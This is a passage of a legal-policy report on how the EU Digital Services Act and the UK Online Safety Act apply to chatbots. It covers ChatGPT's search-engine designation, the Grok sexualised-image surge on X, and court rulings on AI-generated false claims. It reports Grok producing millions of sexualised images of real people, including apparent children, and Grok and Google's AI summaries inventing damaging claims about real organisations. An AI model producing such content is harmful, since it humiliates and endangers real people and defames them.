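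The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, illustrates the difference with an election. The designation should cover ChatGPT's answer when a user asks it to name the candidates, but may not cover a subsequent discussion about whom to vote for. The full decision was still unpublished when The Next Web's article appeared in the week of the announcement, and experts told Politico that it was hard to know OpenAI's exact duties without it.

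Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation more broadly. They note that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", which could include the chat function. They compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. But that example seems to favour the narrow reading, as does WhatsApp, which the Commission designated in January 2026 because of how many people used its public Channels.

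The text of the Act also supports the narrow reading. Under recital 15, if only some of a provider's services fall within the Act, its rules apply only to those services. But ChatGPT is not divided as neatly as WhatsApp. A user types every question into the same box, and the software decides whether to search. The same model may write the answer in both cases, so an assessment of the search function can hardly leave out the model. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore argue that all ChatGPT users should count towards the threshold.

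The narrow reading would leave out much of what worries child safety campaigners. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Politico that ChatGPT was "much more than a search engine". She said the Act's strongest duties did not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on it, or manipulative or addictive design. She wanted the Commission to explain which current rules applied to those risks. Bassini is more hopeful and expects the Commission to be able to require safeguards for users' mental wellbeing inside the app, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk.

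### What OpenAI must do

The table lists the main duties that designation adds.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and wellbeing. |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the service's design, testing its algorithms, checking ages or marking deepfakes. |
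| Crisis response (Article 36) | If the Commission orders it during a serious threat to public security or health, assess and limit the service's contribution to the threat. |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Pay for an audit at least once a year, and respond within a month to recommendations from an audit that is not fully positive. |
| Advertising repository (Article 39) | Keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements, including who paid, whom they targeted and how many people they reached, until a year after each last ran. |
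| Data access (Article 40) | Give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. |
| Compliance staff (Article 41) | Set up a compliance team that is independent of operations, with a head who reports directly to the company's management body. |
| Public reporting (Article 42) | Report on content moderation every six months, and publish the risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report within three months of receiving the audit. |
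| Supervisory fee (Article 43) | Contribute to the Commission's costs, up to 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. |

The advertising repository will matter sooner because OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in Europe in August 2026. Bassini adds that OpenAI may have to offer at least one version without profiling of any recommender system it uses. The Commission would first have to decide when a chatbot is recommending something. If personalised answers count as recommendations, the duty could affect much of ChatGPT.

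Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, because the Act lists media pluralism among the rights at stake. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using the researcher access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Once OpenAI's new duties apply, approved researchers can request its data for a similar study.

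Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers access to data that anyone can see on a service. This helps them study social networks, where posts are public, but will probably yield much less from chatbots, where most conversations are private. To study what ChatGPT tells teenagers about dieting, a researcher would normally need approved status and a data request that protects those teenagers' privacy.

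### Do users get to report answers?

Designation as a search engine does not by itself oblige OpenAI to let people report illegal answers. In the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, Article 16 covers notices about illegal content, and Article 17 covers giving users reasons for a restriction. Both apply to "providers of hosting services", so they bind a search engine only if it counts as a host, which the Act leaves unclear.

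The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Glossary of terms* lists online search engines as a fourth kind of intermediary, alongside mere conduit, caching and hosting services, which would mean that the two articles do not apply to search engines as such. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude the opposite, partly because search engines store users' queries to personalise results and EU legislators rejected a proposal for a separate category. Recital 28 gives some support to both sides. It includes search engines among the services that can benefit from the safe harbours, but only "to the extent that" they qualify as mere conduit, caching or hosting services.

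Even if a search engine is a host, the two articles suit a model's answers poorly. A notice must concern a specific item and give its exact location, such as a web address, but a private answer usually has no such location. A provider must give reasons when it acts against information that the user provided. If ChatGPT refuses to write something or a filter blocks its answer, OpenAI has restricted its own output and would not seem to owe the user an explanation under Article 17. The Act also defines content moderation in terms of information that users provide, so the six-monthly reports might cover filters on prompts but not on answers.

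The articles fit the parts of ChatGPT that store users' material. Under recital 41, a provider that falls into several categories must meet each category's duties for the services concerned. Someone could therefore report a public custom GPT that gives instructions for fraud, and OpenAI would have to consider the notice. If storing prompts counts as hosting, OpenAI would probably also have to give users reasons when it suspends their accounts because of what they typed or uploaded.

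Article 18 would also apply to that stored material. It requires a host to tell the police or courts promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This could be one of the Act's most consequential duties for a chatbot company, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never post. The duty applies only if the company becomes aware of the information, and the Act does not require general monitoring of stored conversations.

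A search engine designation also does not trigger some duties of online platforms, including the complaints system in Article 20 and the duty to protect minors. OpenAI must still consider minors in its risk assessment, and the Commission could press it to provide a good reporting tool to reduce risk, even if Article 16 does not apply.

### The five test cases under EU law

A standalone chatbot that cannot search the web is not a search engine on the ordinary reading of Article 3. If it stores conversations, it may be a hosting service for what users submit, with the duties of a small or large host, including handling notices. Its own answers remain outside the definition of a hosting service. A companion app of this kind could not become a VLOSE, even with 50 million EU users, unless the Commission adopted Lorente and Gardhouse's broader argument.

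Under the Act, a chatbot that searches the whole web is a search engine whatever its size, but the systemic-risk duties apply only after it passes 45 million users and the Commission designates it. If the fitness chatbot in the earlier example added web search, UK law would require it to protect children, while EU law would impose only basic duties such as publishing clear terms and naming a point of contact.

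A social network that includes an image generator is already an online platform, and a picture that a user posts there is information the user asked the network to spread. The generator has no category of its own under the Act. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that the Act could cover large AI models built into a service that the Commission had already designated. That service's risk assessment can then cover the generator, even for pictures that nobody posts.

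A site for user-made characters closely resembles the public part of custom GPTs. It stores character descriptions and makes them public at their creators' request, so it is probably an online platform, though most platform duties do not apply to small companies. The model's replies are not information that a user provided, so the EU definition does not easily support Ofcom's view that everything such a character produces is user-generated content.

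A website where people upload open-weight models is a hosting service, and usually an online platform, so anyone can send it a notice about a file they believe is illegal. A developer that offers only its own model on its own website is not storing someone else's information. A person who runs a copy at home provides no service to anyone, so the Act does not apply to what the model writes there.

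### OpenAI's response and the next chatbots

During the Commission's review, OpenAI said it had disclosed its search figures in line with existing rules, according to a second report by PYMNTS. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that, in its transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024. It would now be awkward for the company to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine, so a dispute over which parts of the product the designation covers seems more likely.

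The Commission could also designate other chatbots with web search. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon advises any service with a large EU audience and search or recommendation features to assume it will eventually be designated. Each service would still need 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that counts only people who use its search function, as OpenAI does, could have a much larger audience before reaching that number.

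The search engine label may have consequences under other laws too. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Commission could name ChatGPT a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, although that law has its own tests for gatekeepers. The label could also help chatbot companies. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 Commission decision lets chatbots with search functions obtain Google's search data if they meet the Act's definition of a search engine.

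## What did the Grok image case show about the rules?

In the last days of 2025, people on the social network X began using Grok, a chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. xAI owned X at the time and offered Grok both inside X and as a separate app and website. Online safety law clearly applied to X but, at least in the UK, hardly applied to the separate app.

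### From launch to restriction

After X launched a photo-editing feature on 29 December, users could ask Grok's public account on the platform to alter a picture in someone else's post, and the account posted the result as a public reply. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned the account for any purpose. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Someone who posted a selfie could therefore find a sexualised version of it directly underneath.

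Demand for Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X said the Grok account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including those who paid. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that this change covered Grok's public posts but not the private Grok assistant inside X. It also noted reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning. Conger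 and colleagues found that neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

### How many images?

Three organisations published counts large enough to compare. The third, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), researches online hate and disinformation.

| Organisation | Images examined | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
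| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model classified the images; a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; a manual check covered a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
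| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random from about 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to the total | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including more than 23,000 images of children |

The results differ partly because the organisations counted different things. The New York Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. None of them could tell from an image whether the person shown had consented, and Bouchaud explicitly made no legal assessment.

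CCDH estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from 101 images in its sample (101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million). Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for classification mistakes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the images as at least 23,000 items of CSAM. This goes further than CCDH, which did not estimate how many of the images met a legal definition.

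Smaller studies produced very different figures. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, saw about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. CCDH's total averages about 190 sexualised images a minute, but it covers 11 days and includes images regardless of consent.

All these studies looked at images that the Grok account had posted publicly. Nobody outside the company can count what people made in the app or on the website. Indicator also reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse images, had found that people used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

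### What Ofcom could investigate

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, and the Online Safety Act treats both child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and the sharing of intimate images without consent as priority offences. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and updated that assessment before making significant changes. It would also check whether X had taken steps to keep CSAM and non-consensual intimate images from UK users, removed them quickly once it knew about them, and kept children away from pornography.

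X might still argue, as Winston Taylor does of Meta's AI accounts, that the Grok account's posts are not user-generated content. Ofcom could answer that the user who requested an image applied the tool and that other users then saw the result. X's public position supports that answer. According to TechSpot, its spokesperson told reporters that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". If X treats the person who requests an image as its uploader, it can hardly argue that the image isn't user-generated content.

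In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it managed, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The only problem Ofcom has made public so far has little to do with Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case page for the company that provides X, reported in October that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes open pornography that should have been blocked. X fixed the fault. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had broken its duties to protect children, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

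As of that October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X respond, and it does not appear to have issued one since. It has not fined X over Grok, and it plans another update before the end of 2026. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

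Ofcom had far less power over xAI. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not currently investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It explained that when a chatbot makes images without searching the internet, the Act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Adding web search to a chatbot would therefore not bring most of its images under the Act.

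In February, Ofcom said it was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the rule that services publishing pornography must check ages. Digital Policy Alert therefore goes too far in describing xAI as outside Ofcom's jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes people in photographs appear undressed, for lacking robust age checks. But an age check only controls who can use the tool, so it doesn't protect an adult whose photograph is altered by another adult. Ofcom does not appear to have opened a case against xAI since February.

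The standalone service may at times have been less private than that analysis assumes. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok.com. If one user can see another's images there, that part of the site may meet the Act's definition of a user-to-user service, and Ofcom could have more power over it than the regulator suggested in February.

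The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, could investigate both X and xAI. It opened an investigation into the development and deployment of Grok on the same day as Ofcom's statement. It is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against using that data to make harmful images. Those questions don't depend on whether anyone shared the images.

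### The European Commission's case

X was already in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act as a very large online platform, so the Commission could examine the decision to build Grok into the network as well as individual images. It opened proceedings on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), these cover whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to wellbeing. They also cover whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before launching Grok features with a critical impact on those risks. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems.

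X had used Grok in its social network in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its own service or as a "related system".

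The January announcement concerned only Grok's functions within X. The Commission could probably apply the systemic-risk duties to Grok's separate app and website only by treating them as "related systems" of X. The dispute over how much of ChatGPT the Commission designated centres on the same phrase.

On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings or a fine over Grok. Its December 2025 fine against X came from a separate case, partly about misleading blue checkmarks. In September, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X had asked the EU's General Court to annul that fine, with support from the US Justice Department.

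### Action in other countries

TechSpot listed the UK, France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil as countries investigating Grok in January, and Conger and colleagues added the United States. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries had banned Grok.

xAI also faces legal claims. Vergnolle mentions accusations that it trained Grok on CSAM and claims that it left out safeguards that are standard in the industry. Clubic reported that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing. That figure is a company's estimate of its exposure, not a total of fines.

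### One model, different legal positions

The private assistant inside X falls between the public account and the separate app, so the table lists it separately.

| Where people used Grok | Did the 14 January limits apply? | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account on X | Yes | Illegal content duties apply to X; Ofcom is investigating | Systemic-risk duties apply to X; the Commission is investigating |
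| Private assistant inside X | Reportedly not | Duties apply to X, but their application to images nobody shares is doubtful | X's risk assessment can cover it |
| Separate app and website | No | Age checks for pornography; other duties only if users can share images or the chatbot searches the web | Systemic-risk duties only if it counts as a system related to X |

Experts told Conger and colleagues that the episode differed from earlier image abuse in how public it was and how many images there were. Both depended on X, which is a reason to treat the public account more strictly. A reply under a woman's own post can humiliate her in front of people she knows, while a file on a stranger's phone may not.

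That reasoning is weaker for sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in the UK even if nobody shares them. Another weakness is that a user can easily save an image from the app and post it elsewhere. The network where it is posted would then have duties to deal with it, but the company whose model made it might have none under the Online Safety Act.

### How X and xAI responded

Neither X nor xAI has given a detailed public answer to the regulators' case. X declined to comment on Ofcom's investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Neither company responded to the New York Times, though xAI replied to Ofcom on 9 January. In public statements, X said that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation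 and non-consensual nudity.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that in early January a post on the Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the post is weak evidence of what the company thought.

X's statements are mainly about punishing users, while the investigations also cover how the company prepared for misuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

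### Was the problem scope or speed?

In the UK, Ofcom believed it had no power over the creation of illegal images on the standalone service, so a faster investigation would not have helped. The criminal law also had a gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, after the surge. Ministers could now give Ofcom the missing power over services under section 216A.

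The rules already covered X, but enforcement was slow. Ofcom opened its case quickly, 12 days after the surge began, but nearly 11 months later it has not announced a provisional decision. It says that investigations typically take months and that X must have a full opportunity to respond. The Grok cases are not unusually slow compared with the European Commission's other cases. Its earlier case against X took two years to produce a fine. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

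No formal investigation could have finished within the nine days of the surge, so the duties most likely to have helped were those X had to meet before launching the feature. Both laws require a new risk assessment before a major change, but neither makes the company wait for a regulator's approval. If X skipped the assessment or did it badly, regulators could only penalise it afterwards, so how well the duty works as a deterrent depends heavily on whether companies expect a prompt and serious penalty.

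Informal pressure may have worked faster. X introduced both restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, although other governments and the public were also pressing it to act. Removing the existing images took longer. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that images remained available through direct links after X had removed the posts.

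Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce its existing ones vigorously. One such new rule, the EU ban on nudification tools, took effect in the week she wrote. Her argument is persuasive for X, whose duties were already in force. It does not apply to the standalone app in the UK, because there was no duty Ofcom could enforce against the creation of illegal images.

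## Can a model's output be illegal content, and who answers for it?

Possessing a sexual image of a child is usually a crime whatever the owner intended, so regulators looking at Grok's images of this kind did not have to establish anyone's intent. Many speech offences, however, depend on what somebody knew or intended, and the law does not recognise a model as knowing or intending anything. A chatbot can therefore write something that would be a crime if a person had written it, without anyone having committed that crime.

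A person harmed by a model's answer may care more about whom they can sue. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for false claims in its AI summaries. In the United States, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230, the main law shielding online services from liability for what others post, covers what a chatbot writes.

### When content amounts to an offence

Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that "amounts to a relevant offence". The relevant offences are the priority offences and most others whose victim is an individual, with a few exceptions such as intellectual property infringement. Content can be illegal under this definition even if nothing connected with it happened in the UK.

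The OSA Network, a group of online safety campaigners, points out that content on its own is not a crime. The Act therefore links content to something a person does. Content amounts to an offence if it is an offence to use the words or images, to possess, view or access them, or to publish or spread them.

Section 192 of the Act sets a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, because a provider cannot examine every post as thoroughly as a court would. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. It must base this judgement on all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the provider's size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

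Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) lists the four most common mental elements as intent, recklessness, dishonesty and knowledge. In most of the UK, recklessness means the person recognised a risk and went ahead anyway, while in Scotland it usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. Moderators have to infer the mental element from context, such as signs that a threat was a joke between friends. When someone reposts a message, the provider must usually consider the reposter's state of mind rather than the original author's, so the same words can be illegal when one account posts them and lawful when another does.

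### Whose state of mind counts for a bot?

Under section 59(12), content can amount to an offence even if a bot generated it. Winston Taylor notes that this covers only the conduct part of a crime, and argues that the Act does not expressly settle whether the provider's or the user's state of mind supplies the mental element. Section 192(7) partly answers this by directing providers to consider the person who actually controls the bot, if they know who that is, and otherwise the person "who may be assumed to control" it. Ofcom's guidance explains that providers must consider a person because bots are not alive and so cannot commit offences.

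This rule suits the bots that social networks had before chatbots. Ofcom describes a bot as software that a person has programmed to carry out "a specific or predefined task", such as posting weather forecasts or phishing links. Anyone who runs a phishing bot almost certainly means to defraud people. But the company behind a chatbot rarely knows what the chatbot will write next. Winston Taylor similarly says that inferring intent is more convincing for a chatbot that follows fixed rules than for a less predictable AI model.

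Several people may also share control of a chatbot, including the user, the character's creator, the operator and the company that trained the model. Section 192(7) does not specify which of them counts. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it ruled that under federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent they use. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the difficulty is working out which person.

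On user-to-user services, section 59(14) limits illegal content to user-generated content, and material from a tool the provider controls often does not count as user-generated. The limit does not apply to search content, so an answer that ChatGPT bases on a web search could be illegal content even though no user wrote it.

Like a model, a company has no mind of its own, so the criminal law has to attribute a person's state of mind to it. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made this easier from 29 June 2026 by providing that if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority, the company commits it too. But a manager must first have committed the offence. An executive who launches a chatbot knowing it sometimes gives dangerous answers may be reckless, but probably does not intend any particular answer.

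In March 2026, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, told the House of Lords that when a chatbot entraps a child, the police have nobody to go after, because they do not treat the chatbot as a person. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she proposed making it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, or to supply one without first assessing that risk. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the supplier did, without needing to find an intention behind a particular answer.

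AI-generated content must still amount to an offence to count as illegal, so the government's power under section 216A does not remove the problem by itself. Ministers could deal with the mental element using the power to amend sections 59(12) and 192(7).

### Three examples

Article 3 of the Digital Services Act defines illegal content more broadly, as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, does not comply with EU law or a member state's law. The information does not have to be criminal, and a guilty state of mind matters only if the law in question requires one. The definition depends heavily on national law, so the same sentence can be illegal content in one country and not in another.

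The table compares how the two Acts apply to three kinds of generated content. It lists the suicide offence for England and Wales.

| Generated content | Main UK offence | State of mind required | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sexual image of a child | Making, possessing or distributing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child | Broadly, knowledge of what the person is making or has; no intent to harm | Illegal content, with limited exceptions in national law |
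| Reply that encourages suicide | Encouraging or assisting another person's suicide | Intent to encourage or assist | Depends on national law |
| False statement about a real person | Usually none; in some cases the false communications offence | Knowledge that the statement is false, and intent to cause harm | Illegal content if it breaks national law, including civil law on reputation |

The image is the easiest to classify, because most of the evidence is in the picture. UK law covers pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A moderator doesn't need to know why a person wanted the image or whether they planned to share it. Ofcom advises that CSAM remains illegal content each time someone reshares it, while for most other offences, whether reshared content is illegal depends on the new sharer's state of mind. One defence covers someone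 who received an image without asking for it and promptly deleted it, but a user who typed a request for one could hardly rely on that.

Even here, a moderator may have to judge the apparent age of a person who does not exist. An image that only its maker can see may also be a crime to possess, yet not be illegal content under the Act because of section 59(14).

The second example is harder. Suppose an adult tells a companion chatbot that they want to die, and the chatbot replies approvingly. The reply could encourage suicide, but the offence also requires someone to have intended that. The user cannot be the offender, because the offence concerns another person's suicide. The operator probably wanted the chatbot to be agreeable, not to encourage a customer's suicide. If another user had written the chatbot's character to urge people to kill themselves, the provider could infer intent from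 those instructions. Otherwise it may have no grounds to infer an offence, however dangerous the reply is.

The Online Safety Act's child safety duties avoid this problem. As Winston Taylor explains, whether content is harmful to children depends on its effect on them, not on who or what created it. A reply that encourages suicide can therefore count as harmful to a 15-year-old even if nobody intended harm. On user-to-user services, though, these duties also apply only to user-generated content.

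In the third example, an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the chatbot invents a conviction for fraud. The applicant may be able to sue for defamation, but defamation is a civil wrong in the UK, so the statement is not illegal content on that ground. The false communications offence applies when someone sends information they know to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Nobody knew this claim was false when the model generated it, and its audience was the employer, not the applicant. A person who later learned that the claim was false and sent it to the applicant to cause distress might commit the offence.

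Under the Digital Services Act, the invented conviction is illegal content wherever it breaks national defamation law. If someone posted it on a social network, the applicant could send the network a notice. The duty to handle notices applies only to hosting services, so it less clearly covers the chatbot's original answer.

The mental element matters less in day-to-day moderation than these examples suggest. Ofcom accepts that a provider need not judge whether content is illegal if it enforces terms of service that ban at least as much as the law does. A chatbot company can therefore block every reply that encourages suicide, whatever anyone intended. A provider also need not judge each item for its risk assessment, since it can estimate how likely a feature is to produce illegal content. But the legal definition of illegal content still sets the minimum a provider must meet. If a company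 chose to allow replies that encourage suicide to adults, Ofcom would have to show an offence before it could rely on the duties about illegal content.

### What safe harbours protect

Who must pay compensation for a model's answer depends on ordinary civil law and on whether the company can use a safe harbour, not on how online safety law classifies the answer.

The safe harbour for hosts in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act covers only information that a user provided and asked the host to store. A host loses this protection if it knowingly leaves illegal material up. Even a protected host may have to obey a court order to stop or prevent an infringement. The UK has kept a similar rule from earlier EU law.

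Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives companies more protection. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company generally keeps this protection even after someone tells it that a post is false. The main exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

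Both rules assume that someone other than the company wrote the material and that an injured person can, at least in principle, pursue that author. When a company's own model makes up a claim, there may be no other author to pursue.

### Does a provider's own answer qualify?

The argument that it does not can be set out in six steps:

1. Both safe harbours cover only information that someone other than the company provided.
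2. A chatbot's answer is new text. No user or website provided that wording, and sometimes nobody had ever made the claim in it.
3. The model is not a legal person, so it cannot be the other party that provided the information.
4. The company chose to offer the model and controls its instructions and filters, so it is responsible for at least part of what the model writes.
5. In the United States, partial responsibility is enough to make the company an information content provider. In the EU, a company that composes information is doing more than storing it for a user.
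6. The safe harbours therefore do not cover the answer.

The first and third steps are hard to dispute, so most disagreement is about the second and fourth. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it only removes a defence. To hold the company liable, the injured person must still prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong.

The argument that the user's prompt supplies the content is convincing when a user pastes in a false accusation and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling. It is much less convincing when the user asks what a person is known for and the chatbot makes up a crime. American courts already have a way to separate these cases. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The model supplied the unlawful part only in the second example.

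Grok's altered photographs fall between the two. The user supplied the photograph and asked for the woman in it to appear undressed, so the idea was the user's. But xAI's model created the sexual image, and that looks like a material contribution.

Companies can also argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written. The argument is strongest when a chatbot searches the web and accurately repeats a false claim from a page it cites. American courts have generally let websites make light edits to other people's posts without losing Section 230 protection, and a short, faithful summary might not be very different. The argument is weaker if the summary adds a claim or leaves out an important qualification. It is weaker still for an answer the model writes from its weights, because there may be no identifiable source.

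The US Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. At a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not protect such text when it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. The court later decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

### The German rulings

The fullest judicial answer so far is LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's decision on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's online shop. The resulting overview began with "yes", described the publisher as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and linked it to companies it had nothing to do with. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

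The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February, first by email and then, as Google told them to, through an online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. By the time of the judgment on 28 May, the overview had changed.

Google offered two versions of the rearrangement argument. It said that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it had to act only after someone told it of an obvious violation. It also said that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew not to trust AI summaries blindly.

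The court rejected them and held that the overviews were Google's own content. It noted that Google's AI had reworded and restructured the material, added advice for readers, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with its sources. Readers' ability to check the links did not excuse Google, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it.

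The court therefore refused to apply Article 6, because Google was not acting only as a host. It also refused to apply the more lenient rules that German courts had developed for ordinary search results. Those rules exist because people cannot use the internet sensibly without search engines, but the court thought they could manage without AI summaries. It added that protecting Google could leave victims with no remedy, because the false claims did not appear on the linked pages.

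The court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had generated the opinions in the overview and they did not reflect any person's convictions. The publisher also did not have to prove that Google had known or intended anything, because German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction.

The German judgment against Google has a fairly narrow direct effect, although Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls it ground-breaking. It is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It bars Google from repeating particular statements and awards no damages. The court refused to ban two of the statements the publisher complained about, one because the publisher had not shown it was false and the other because it did not appear in the overviews. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before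 anyone complains, because someone had already complained in this case. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision appears to have followed.

The injunction does address a weakness of notice and takedown. Google pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because the same algorithms might produce it again. The order therefore applies to future answers as well as those the publisher found.

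An earlier order, LG Hamburg (2025), concerned a public post by Grok's account on X. In August 2025, the account replied that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible because it operated the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there. It barred xAI from repeating the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected the idea that readers would not take an AI's posts as statements of fact, partly because Grok itself described its answers as based on facts.

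The Hamburg order is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't discuss the Digital Services Act or the role of the user who prompted the reply. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German readers, not merely because Grok was available in Germany. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) says a Hamburg ruling on the same kind of claim covers publicly accessible misinformation. The Munich judgment goes further because it covers overviews that Google generated in response to individual searches.

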